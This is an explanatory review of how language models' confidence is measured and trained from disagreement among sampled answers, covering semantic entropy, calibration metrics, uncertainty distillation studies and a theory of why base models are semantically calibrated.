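# Does confidence learned from sample disagreement still track what a language model knows?

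## What does it mean for a model's stated confidence to track its own knowledge?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random, favoring the likelier ones. The same question can therefore get different answers. For example, a small model asked ten times for the capital of France might answer Paris six times, Lyon three times and Rome once. Researchers treat this disagreement as a sign of uncertainty and usually measure it in one of two ways.

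Sample agreement is the share of answers that have the same meaning as the most common one, here 6/10 = 0.6. Semantic entropy also takes account of how the remaining answers spread. If p_k is the share of answers with meaning k, then

SE = −Σ p_k ln p_k = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms. The entropy is zero when all ten answers agree and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 when all ten differ. The two measures can part ways: if the four stray answers had been four different cities, agreement would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to about 1.23.

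Neither calculation uses the fact that Paris is right. Swap the counts, so that Lyon comes up six times and Paris three, and agreement and entropy stay exactly where they were, while the share of correct answers, the empirical accuracy, drops from 0.6 to 0.3. Empirical accuracy needs an answer key. Agreement doesn't, which is much of its appeal, since one can compute it on questions that nobody has graded. (Ten samples are not many, though. If the model's true rate for Paris is 0.6, the share of Paris in a batch of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.15.)

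Repeated sampling began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning per problem and took the majority answer. This raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They also found that the share of samples that gave the majority answer correlated with accuracy, and suggested using it to estimate uncertainty.

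Majority voting works when answers match exactly, as numbers do. For free text, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group sampled answers by meaning, then compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers go in one group if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. In their example, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings.

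*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The alternatives, including entropy over raw strings, scored between 0.687 and 0.698. A simplified version that only counts answers, as in the Paris example, did about as well as the full one.

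### Source and student

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as sampling one. A model can instead be trained to give its stated confidence with a single answer, as a figure such as "60%" or a phrase such as "medium confidence". The labels for this training come from repeated sampling. The procedure involves two models, even when they seem to be the same one: a source model, whose repeated answers supply the labels, and a student, which learns from them. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, for example, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled a model, attached confidence phrases to its answers and trained the same model on the result. They rightly describe the outcome as a second model, because training changed its weights and may have changed what it can answer.

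The source and student can come to differ much more than that, because a modern model goes through several rounds of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence of later training stages, with every intermediate version of the model open to inspection. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example answers. Preference tuning teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems and rewards the attempts that pass a fixed, rule-based check, whereas older methods used a learned model of human preference (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

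Suppose a laboratory collects confidence labels from a base model and then trains that model with SFT and RLVR. On some questions, the base model was right half the time and the trained model is nearly always right. On others, the trained model may have become worse. The labels for these questions are now out of date, and the problem is whether the trained model's stated confidence still matches those labels or reflects what it can do now.

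Some evidence on this question comes from a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for every input token in each of several dozen layers. The model produces its answer from the state at the last position. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that researchers can record, replace and restore every hidden state. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict something from these states, such as whether the coming answer will be correct. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method and its known limits in *Probing Classifiers*.

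### Good ranking, bad calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its size n_b:

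ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The Brier score is simpler. It is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the confidences are ranked, not on their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with ties counting as half.

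These scores can disagree badly. Take ten answers, five right and five wrong, and two ways of assigning confidence to them.

| Confidence written | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on each right answer, 90% on each wrong one | 0.425 | 0.406 | 1.0 |
| 50% on every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The confidences in the top row rank the answers perfectly but are far too high. The bottom row is perfectly calibrated, but its ten identical numbers don't help anyone decide which answers to check. The fault in the top row is much easier to repair, because anyone with a few graded answers can learn to read "90%" as "probably wrong", whereas no rescaling will separate identical numbers. Yet the bottom row has the better Brier score. The top row's ECE also depends on bin width, and becomes 0.475 when the bins are narrow enough to separate 90% from 95%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026)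 criticize this sensitivity in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and warn that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by stating its average accuracy every time.

Something close to that happens in practice. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, a probe and sample agreement on the same 842 questions, using small models from the Qwen2.5 family. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070 for sample agreement. But it had the worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147, and the reason shows up when one splits that score into parts:

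Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, resolution is how much accuracy varies across confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers. Sample agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average. These models had no special training in stating their agreement, so the result is little guide to how well such training works. But a low ECE after training would be weak evidence that a student's confidence tracks its knowledge question by question.

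### Three senses of "knowledge"

A model's knowledge may mean, first, the chance that it answers correctly, which can be estimated from its accuracy under a particular way of asking. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked four questions about each fact, graded eight answers to each question, and counted the fact as known only if more than half the answers to every question were right. The questions used two wordings and asked about the fact in both directions, because a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig may fail when asked which band played its first gig there. Accuracy also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. A comparison between source and student therefore has to use the same prompt and settings for both, since a difference in accuracy could otherwise come from how the question was asked.

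People also use the word "knowledge" for a settled belief, which may be false. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural definition on which a model believes something if it consistently gives that answer when asked directly. Sample agreement measures this consistency almost by definition, and semantic entropy measures the lack of it, although samples will also vary when a question has several right answers. Philosophers would not call such a belief knowledge. *Are language models rational?* (2024) reserves that term for beliefs that are true and especially well supported. A model that wrongly answers "Lyon" in all ten samples has a very firm belief, with an agreement of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

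Language models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors where 15 random samples all agreed with the model's wrong default answer. Semantic entropy distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two datasets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors where the samples varied. The low scores are partly a result of selecting errors for their agreement, but they show that a measure based on disagreement can miss errors a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues had already described their method, semantic entropy, as a detector of arbitrary errors, not systematic ones.

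A model's hidden states also contain information that does not appear in its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines this exactly. For a given question, a method scores the right answers and the plausible wrong ones. The model's knowledge, relative to that method, is the share of all right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A method that uses only the model's output probabilities measures external knowledge, and a probe of the hidden states measures internal knowledge. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe does better than every external method by a clear margin.

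Across three open-weight models and about 1,700 questions, Gekhman and colleagues found an average relative gap of 40%, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. These answers count as perfectly known when measured by the probe but unknown when measured by accuracy.

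Calderon and colleagues find something similar without examining the models' internals. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark when given the Wikipedia text that preceded them, but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer plain questions without reasoning first. Information in a model's hidden states also doesn't automatically reach its output. When Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, probes separated the two well, but the models' answers often ranked them in the wrong order.

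What a probe measures depends on its training labels. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on whether answers were correct. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a model's samples would disagree, so it uses the hidden states to measure how firmly the model holds a belief. Like sample agreement, it would presumably give high confidence to a wrong answer that the model repeats ten times out of ten. "The hidden states contain the model's uncertainty" can therefore refer to correctness or to firmness of belief, and the two differ when the model is consistently wrong.

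### Splitting the error

A stated confidence of 65% is a claim about the chance that the answer beside it is right, so the natural standard for it is the first sense of knowledge. Write c for the student's stated confidence, a for the source model's sample agreement, and p_source and p_student for the two models' chances of being right. Then

c − p_student = (c − a) + (a − p_source) + (p_source − p_student).

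This equation holds for any values, since a and p_source cancel on the right. It is useful because each bracketed term has a separate cause. The learning error, c − a, is the difference between the confidence the student writes and the label it was meant to learn. The label error, a − p_source, is the difference between the source's agreement and its accuracy. Hager and colleagues note that the frequency of an answer may not be a well-calibrated probability, so they fit a correction for this error on graded questions before any training. The last term, p_source − p_student, is the change in knowledge, which a correction fitted to the source cannot affect.

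For example, if c = 0.65, a = 0.6, p_source = 0.5 and p_student = 0.9, the learning error is +0.05, the label error is +0.1 and the change of knowledge is −0.4. These add up to −0.25, so the student is underconfident by 25 percentage points, even though it learned its labels almost perfectly and the labels were only slightly too high.

These figures are best read as averages over questions that all had an agreement of 0.6. On any single question, an exact agreement of 0.6 means that the source is right 60% of the time if the common answer is correct, and at most 40% if it isn't. A group of such questions can still average 50%, for instance if the common answer is right on two thirds of them and the right answer has a share of 0.3 on the others. Calibration is a property of groups. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define it for sampled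 answers as the condition that, among questions where the most likely meaning has a probability of 70%, that meaning should be correct 70% of the time.

The bracketed terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. If the student writes 0.9 on the same group, its learning error rises from +0.05 to +0.3, but its total error is zero. Anyone who scores it against its training labels will conclude that the training went badly. A student that copies the label exactly, c = 0.6, has no learning error but is underconfident by 0.3. If a student's confidence somehow reflects its current state, it will differ from an out-of-date label in the right direction, and that difference will count as learning error.

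But a large departure in the right direction doesn't prove that the student's confidence tracks its own knowledge, since later training may have made it more confident on all questions. Separating the two explanations requires questions with the same old label but different histories. Suppose the source had an agreement of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.5 on two groups of questions, and the student's accuracy has since risen to 0.9 on one group and stayed at 0.5 on the other.

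| Student | Confidence on the improved group | Error | Confidence on the unchanged group | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the old label | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| More confident everywhere | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Follows its current accuracy | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last two students would be indistinguishable on the improved group alone. An old label can also become correct by luck. If the student had improved only from 0.5 to 0.6, the gain of 0.1 would have cancelled the label's original error of +0.1, and a student that merely repeated the old label of 0.6 would look perfectly calibrated.

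To test whether confidence tracks the student's settled belief rather than its accuracy, we can replace p_student with the student's current sample agreement, a_student. The error is then (c − a) + (a − a_student), which has no label error and needs no answer key. The two measures can give opposite results for the same student. If further training has made it give the same wrong answer to a question every time, a stated confidence of 100% matches its agreement exactly, but its accuracy is 0%.

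## How is a model trained to state the disagreement among its samples?

In their Uncertainty Distillation method, Hager and colleagues start with 20,000 questions whose answers they know and sample N = 100 answers to each. They then group the answers that mean the same thing and count each group. Because the questions are multiple choice, they only need to extract the chosen option and standardize punctuation and capitalization. An answer that appears in n of the 100 samples has the frequency f = n/100.

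Next they turn frequencies into probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a function c(f) to the graded answers. The only constraint is that a more frequent answer never gets a lower probability than a less frequent one. If answers with a frequency of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, c(0.9) is about 0.7. They then divide the probability scale into five equal bins and give each a phrase, from "very low confidence" for the bottom fifth to "very high confidence" for the top fifth. Finally, they add the matching phrase after each answer and fine-tune the model on these texts in the ordinary way. If the model reasoned before answering, the text also includes one of the sampled chains of reasoning, picked at random.

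If c(0.6) = 0.5 and c(0.3) = 0.25 for the model that answered Paris six times, Lyon three times and Rome once, the student trains on "Paris (medium confidence)" and perhaps on "Lyon (low confidence)". The training data always includes the right answer if it came up even once in a hundred samples, but in the main experiments it includes at most one wrong answer per question.

Hager and colleagues tested this on two small models, using MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. In the table, "20 samples" means a measure of semantic uncertainty computed from 20 answers at test time, and "only prompted" means the same model was asked to state its confidence without being trained to do so.

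| Model and test | AUROC, trained | AUROC, 20 samples | AUROC, only prompted | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, only prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.587 | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.646 | 0.548 | 53.2% | 61.3% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.603 | 0.539 | 71.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.601 | 0.545 | 65.3% | 68.5% |

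The trained models, using one answer per question, had the highest AUROC in all four cases, ahead of twenty samples, token probabilities and a predictor that reads hidden states. This is weak evidence that a written phrase holds more information than twenty samples do. The trained models' labels came from a hundred samples and an answer key, and Hager and colleagues sorted the baselines' continuous scores into five categories, which discards some of their ranking. Each method's AUROC was also computed on its own answers, which differ between methods.

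Hager and colleagues report no notable drop in overall accuracy. However, the trained model was less accurate than the prompted baseline, which used the same prompt, in every comparison, by as much as 8 points for Llama on MMLU. Other baselines, which also leave the model's weights unchanged, scored as low as 51% in that same test, so the prompt and the sampling method seem to affect accuracy about as much as the training does.

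Removing the isotonic step lowered Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA from 0.784 to 0.680. The step uses a function that never decreases, so it can't reverse the order of two answers, but it can change which of the five confidence phrases each answer gets. This probably explains the difference. An overconfident model gives many answers with a frequency near 1, and without a correction nearly all of them would be labeled "very high confidence", leaving the student little to learn from.

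Including wrong answers in the training data can raise AUROC but lower accuracy. Hager and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers on Instruct-T5, an older, smaller model whose training they had kept free of the test tasks. With no wrong answers, its AUROC was 0.723 and its accuracy 52.9%. With up to three per question, AUROC rose to 0.757 and accuracy fell to 44.7%. A model trained on "Lyon (low confidence)" learns to give Lyon as an answer as well as to attach low confidence to it. Training on right answers alone seems to have raised accuracy by about 14 points, since the token-probability baseline's accuracy was only 38.7%. On FLAN-T5, which had already seen the questions during its instruction tuning, accuracy hardly changed.

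### Agreement labels and accuracy labels

Uncertainty Distillation uses the answer key to correct its frequencies. One could also train on raw agreement and use no key at all, or go further and grade every sample. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, compared the first two options. They sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, kept the most common answer, and gave it the label

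ĉ = a(s) + ε,

where s is the sample agreement, a(s) is the share of most common answers that were right among all questions with that agreement, and ε is random noise of at most 0.05 either way. The correction can be large. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, they give the example of an agreement of 0.8 that corresponds to an accuracy of only 0.35. (The noise stops the student from learning a handful of fixed values. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the student wrote 81 different confidences with noise and 12 without, but its calibration and ranking were about the same.)

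The next table shows how the labels differ if answers with an agreement of 0.6 are right half the time and unanimous answers are right 80% of the time.

| Label | Use of the answer key | Paris in 6 of 10 samples | Lyon in 10 of 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | 60% | 100% |
| Corrected agreement | One average for each level of agreement | 50% | 80% |
| Empirical accuracy | Every question | 60% | 0% |

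The correction lowers the label for every unanimous answer by the same amount. This makes confidence better calibrated on average, but a unanimous wrong answer such as Lyon still gets the same label as a unanimous right one. Only labels based on empirical accuracy separate the two, so a student that learns those labels well must use something other than how consistently the source model gave its answer.

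The results from Steyvers and colleagues fit this. GPT-4.1-mini ranked its answers about equally well after training on raw or corrected labels, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, 0.79 and 0.76 on GSM8K, and 0.85 and 0.83 on TriviaQA. But its ECE was 0.31, 0.37 and 0.23 with raw labels and 0.05, 0.04 and 0.08 with corrected ones, because the model trained on raw labels had learned the source's overconfidence as well as its ranking.

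Before any training, the same model had an ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K and an AUROC of 0.53. The AUROC fairly reflects how uninformative its confidence was, but the ECE exaggerates the problem. Steyvers and colleagues had removed some of the questions on which all samples agreed from both the training and the test data. This left a much harder set than usual, and a model that always writes 90% has its worst ECE on hard questions.

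### A pre-registered failure

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on accuracy labels. Cacioli pre-registered the study, filing the plan before collecting the data. The study sampled ten answers from the model to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on falsehoods.

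This attempt failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence labels. Most of the remaining questions were labeled 95%, and a model can fit such data by writing 95% every time.

Cacioli then put the missing questions back and repeated the training with the same settings, which raised AUROC to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same answers but with the percentages shuffled among the questions, scored 0.501, so practice in writing percentages doesn't explain the gain. The retraining result is exploratory because Cacioli devised the repair after seeing the failure and tried it on one model with one random seed.

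The student seems to need a spread of confidence labels, and training on wrong answers is one way to provide it. Instruct-T5 reached an AUROC of 0.723 without any wrong answers in training. Hager and colleagues keep right answers that the source rarely gave, and these get low labels, whereas Cacioli's filter removed most such questions.

The repaired model gave nearly all of its 1,000 answers a confidence of either 5% (494 answers) or 95% (498). Its labels had been nearly binary too, because the source got all ten samples right on 963 questions, all ten wrong on 729, and a mix on the other 308. Answers marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so the stated figures were too extreme by about 17 and 18 points. A user could read 5% as "probably wrong" and 95% as "probably right", but could not rely on either as a probability.

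Cacioli also estimates how much information the training lost. The ten-sample count itself has an AUROC of 0.999, the student reached 0.774, and the ratio implies a loss of 22.5%. On that formula, however, a coin toss would preserve half of the information, because chance is 0.5. Measured above chance, the student kept

(0.774 − 0.5) / (0.999 − 0.5) ≈ 0.55,

so it lost about 45%.

The 0.999 is misleading because the signal behind it counts correct samples, which requires an answer key. Cacioli nevertheless calls the signal self-consistency and writes that it comes from the model's own samples, not from an outside authority on what is correct. A model that gets a question right ten times out of ten will almost certainly get it right again, so a score near 1 is nearly guaranteed. Agreement computed without the key would do worse wherever the model is consistently wrong. More useful comparisons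 are the entropy of the first answer token, which scored 0.701, and the best linear probe of the untrained model's hidden states, which scored 0.837. By that measure, the training brought much, but not all, of the available information into the model's text.

### Transfer to new subjects and new tasks

If a student has learned something general about its own uncertainty, its confidence should also be informative on subjects it didn't train on. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA together and tested it on medicine, law and common misconceptions. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 in medicine, from 0.58 to 0.63 in law and from 0.67 to 0.73 on misconceptions, which were smaller gains than on the training subjects. Calibration improved less reliably, with ECE falling in medicine and law but rising from 0.10 to 0.18 on misconceptions. This makes sense because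 a(s) is an average over the training questions, and the same agreement of 0.8 can correspond to different accuracies in trivia and law.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the model pick which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on numerical confidence didn't improve these comparisons at all, and training on the comparisons didn't improve numerical confidence. Training on both tasks did help, raising the AUROC of numerical confidence in medicine to 0.79. They infer that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines instead of basing both on one estimate of its uncertainty. That is plausible, but a model could also have a single estimate and have learned only one way to express it. With Llama-3.1-70B, joint training made the comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone, so the benefit isn't general.

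Cacioli's repaired model was trained only on trivia, but its AUROC on MMLU rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, an increase that knowledge gained from trivia training can hardly explain. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, which Cacioli scored with a different parser, and the change of format may account for some of the increase in accuracy.

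### A separate predictor

A developer can also leave the language model as it is and train a small second model to predict the disagreement. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, do this with as few as two answers per question and no answer key. Let S be the chance that a new sample agrees with the first answer. They draw one new sample and record B = 1 if it agrees and B = 0 if it doesn't. For a single question this is a coin toss with probability S and reveals very little. But for any score U that one computes from the first answer,

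E[B | U] = E[S | U],

so among many questions with a similar score, the share of agreeing pairs estimates their average agreement. A logistic regression on the model's last hidden state learns such a score, and an isotonic regression on a separate set of questions then corrects it. The whole procedure takes 400 questions and 800 generated answers.

Across 36 combinations of reasoning models and datasets, the predictor had an average ECE of 0.083, against 0.268 for confidence that the models stated when prompted. Its AUROC was 0.685, against 0.635 for stated confidence and 0.836 for agreement among 100 fresh samples. The predictor's gain over chance was therefore about 55% of the gain from full sampling, or 62% when it was trained on five answers per question. The same predictor trained on correctness labels reached an AUROC of only 0.732, so most of the shortfall has more to do with how much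 a simple regression can extract from a hidden state with a few hundred examples than with using agreement as the label.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the predictor's calibration error with respect to agreement shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. They then bound the error with respect to correctness, Z, for a stated confidence C:

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|.

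The terms on the right correspond to the learning error and the label error from the previous section. The proof covers only the learning error, and only when new questions resemble the old ones. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is consistently wrong, the predictor may inherit the error. No term accounts for a change in the model's knowledge, since the setup has one fixed model.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, predict the whole distribution of answers. They sample 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions and convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. A small network, with at most about 10 million parameters, then learns to predict the distribution q of these vectors from the language model's hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer exists. (When a model can predict its own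 answers in this way is a matter for the next section.) The uncertainty score is

H₂ = −log ∫ q(z)² dz,

which is low when the predicted answers lie close together.

On TriviaQA the network's average AUROC was 0.708, slightly above the 0.699 for the spread of the 32 sampled vectors. On MMLU it was slightly below, at 0.623 against 0.647. Semantic entropy did better than either, with 0.804 and 0.663, so the network had roughly matched a fairly weak measure. Phillips and colleagues offer an explanation for the cases where the network did better than the spread it was trained to predict. When all 32 answers agree, the measured spread is zero whether they are right or wrong, but the network gives a graded score based on what it learned from similar questions. The network can therefore improve on its training labels without a new source of labels. It did better on models where it reproduced the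 sampled uncertainty more closely, and Phillips and colleagues advise checking this on held-out questions before relying on it.

A separate predictor can't change the model's answers, which is a practical advantage. But it depends on the hidden states of one version of the model, so it may not work after the model is trained further.

### A mismatch from the start

When a model learns to write its own confidence, a label can be wrong as soon as training ends. Suppose the label "60%" belongs to the source's answer, Paris, but the student answers Lyon. The student writes its confidence after its answer, so it could in principle take that answer into account. Training on the data of Hager and colleagues encourages this, because the same question can appear with a right answer at one level of confidence and a wrong answer at another. Steyvers and colleagues and Cacioli use a single answer per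 question, so a student can fit their data by learning how confident to be about each question, whatever it answers. It would then write "Lyon, 60%".

Cacioli's labels are also flawed because they give the source's accuracy on the question, not the probability that the chosen answer is right. If three samples out of ten are right but the most common answer is wrong, that wrong answer still gets a label of about a third. Few questions in this study fell between the extremes, so the flaw did little harm, but it could matter for a model with more varied answers.

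Training can change many of a model's answers. The repaired Gemma model lost 7.5 points of accuracy on 1,000 questions, so at least 75 answers went from right to wrong. The number is probably higher, because any answers that went from wrong to right would have offset some of the losses. Cacioli acknowledges that the higher AUROC may partly reflect the new answers being easier to sort into right and wrong. The suggested remedy is to train the model to repeat its original answer word for word and then add a confidence. Steyvers and colleagues come close to this by training on the source's most common answer. They found no significant change in accuracy, which is reassuring but doesn't establish that the individual answers stayed the same.

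In the previous section's equation, p_source − p_student can be nonzero even when a single training run separates source and student. Its size depends on how one measures it. For Llama on MMLU, the prompt that asks for a confidence gives 0.613 − 0.532, or about +0.08, so the training appears to have reduced the model's knowledge. But Hager and colleagues drew their 100 samples with a prompt that didn't ask for a confidence. The token-probability baseline used that prompt and had an accuracy of 0.511, which makes the difference about −0.02 and suggests a small gain instead.

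### What developers document

Developers have published similar procedures for their own models, mostly to teach them when to decline a question. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes one that starts from a passage in the training data. Llama 3 writes a factual question about the passage, answers it several times without seeing the passage, and grades the answers against it. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training example. Meta says this stage was meant to make the model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

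According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft did much the same for its small model phi-4, which would otherwise almost never admit ignorance. The developers ran the model several times on each trivia question, then trained it to give the correct answer if it was usually right and to refuse if it was usually wrong. They then built pairs for preference tuning, in which a correct answer was preferred to a refusal if the model was sometimes right, and a refusal was preferred to a wrong answer if it was sometimes wrong. Both datasets relied on how often the base phi-4 had been right, so if preference tuning came after supervised fine-tuning, as it usually does, its labels reflected what the model could answer before that fine-tuning.

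These labels are a coarse form of empirical accuracy, based on an answer key and limited to two levels. They can identify a fact that the model consistently gets wrong, which raw agreement would miss, but they don't teach the model to distinguish 60% from 80%.

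## When does sample agreement show what a model knows?

Agreement is a good label only if the answers that the source model gives consistently also tend to be right. For a base model that answers short questions directly, consistency tracks correctness surprisingly closely. Nakkiran and colleagues measured this and have a theory of why it happens.

The theory starts with a collapsing function B, which takes a question x and the full text z of an answer and returns one of K meanings, the same kind of grouping that semantic entropy uses. Adding up the probabilities of all the texts in a class gives the model's distribution over meanings:

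π_x(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every z with B(x, z) = k.

The semantic confidence is the largest of these probabilities, π_x(k*), where k* is the most likely meaning. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches the accuracy of the most likely meaning at every level:

E[ 1{k* is right} − π_x(k*) | π_x(k*) ] = 0.

Sample agreement estimates π_x(k*) from a limited number of samples. (The estimate runs slightly high when samples are few, because it always takes the largest count.)

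### Why predicting text should produce calibration

A base model learns by minimizing cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on a large group of questions it puts 70% on its favourite meaning, which is right only 60% of the time. One could multiply the probability of every text in that class by 0.64 and rescale everything to add up to 1. Confidence would drop to 60%, and the part of the loss that depends on it would fall from

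−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696 to −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673.

That is an improvement of 0.023 nats per answer, even though the model has learned no new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a well-trained base model shouldn't have such easy improvements left.

They prove part of this argument. A model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss, and an approximate version holds for models that are nearly calibrated. But the possible reduction in loss shrinks with the square of the calibration error. Ten points of overconfidence add 0.023 nats to the loss, while two points add only about 0.001, so training does little to correct the last few points.

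The harder part is that a language model can't adjust a whole answer at once. It writes token by token, so it has to start favouring or avoiding "Paris" answers at the first token. To do this, it would multiply the probability of each candidate token by

1 + (e^τ − 1) · g,

where e^τ is the factor for the class (0.64 above) and g is the chance that the answer ends up in the favourite class if that token comes next. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with access to these chances needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment. But this establishes only that a model could represent the adjustment, and they have no proof that training would find it.

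The remaining step is an assumption, taken from earlier theoretical work, that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. This seems plausible, since it doesn't require the model to be nearly perfect. If it holds, a base model should be calibrated wherever it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it can't predict which answer is right.

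### Direct answers, post-training and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in over 650 evaluations, on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, the second of which is mostly competition-level. Each prompt contained five worked examples. They asked the models for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in maths only, written reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought). They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, the setting at which samples follow the model's own probabilities.

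Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This included models with under a billion parameters, and calibration did not visibly depend on size or accuracy. On the competition problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a calibration error (a smoothed form of ECE) of about 0.03 when it answered directly and about 0.20 when it used a chain of thought.

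Models that had gone through instruction tuning were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated and the other two were better. The theory predicts this difference, because SFT also minimizes cross-entropy, and a model can minimize that loss only by giving the true probabilities. DPO's objective lacks this property. Still, this is a single family of three models, and the theory doesn't say that DPO or reinforcement learning must ruin calibration, only that nothing in it protects calibration there. (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar average effect of instruction tuning across six pairs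 of models.)

Some of the errors look too large to come from overconfidence alone. Several post-trained Qwen3 models have errors above 0.9 on the competition problems, which requires near-unanimous answers that are nearly all wrong. A problem with the answer format could also produce this pattern.

Base models with a chain of thought were instead underconfident. Suppose 60% of a model's chains reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then right on almost every question, even though agreement is only 0.6.

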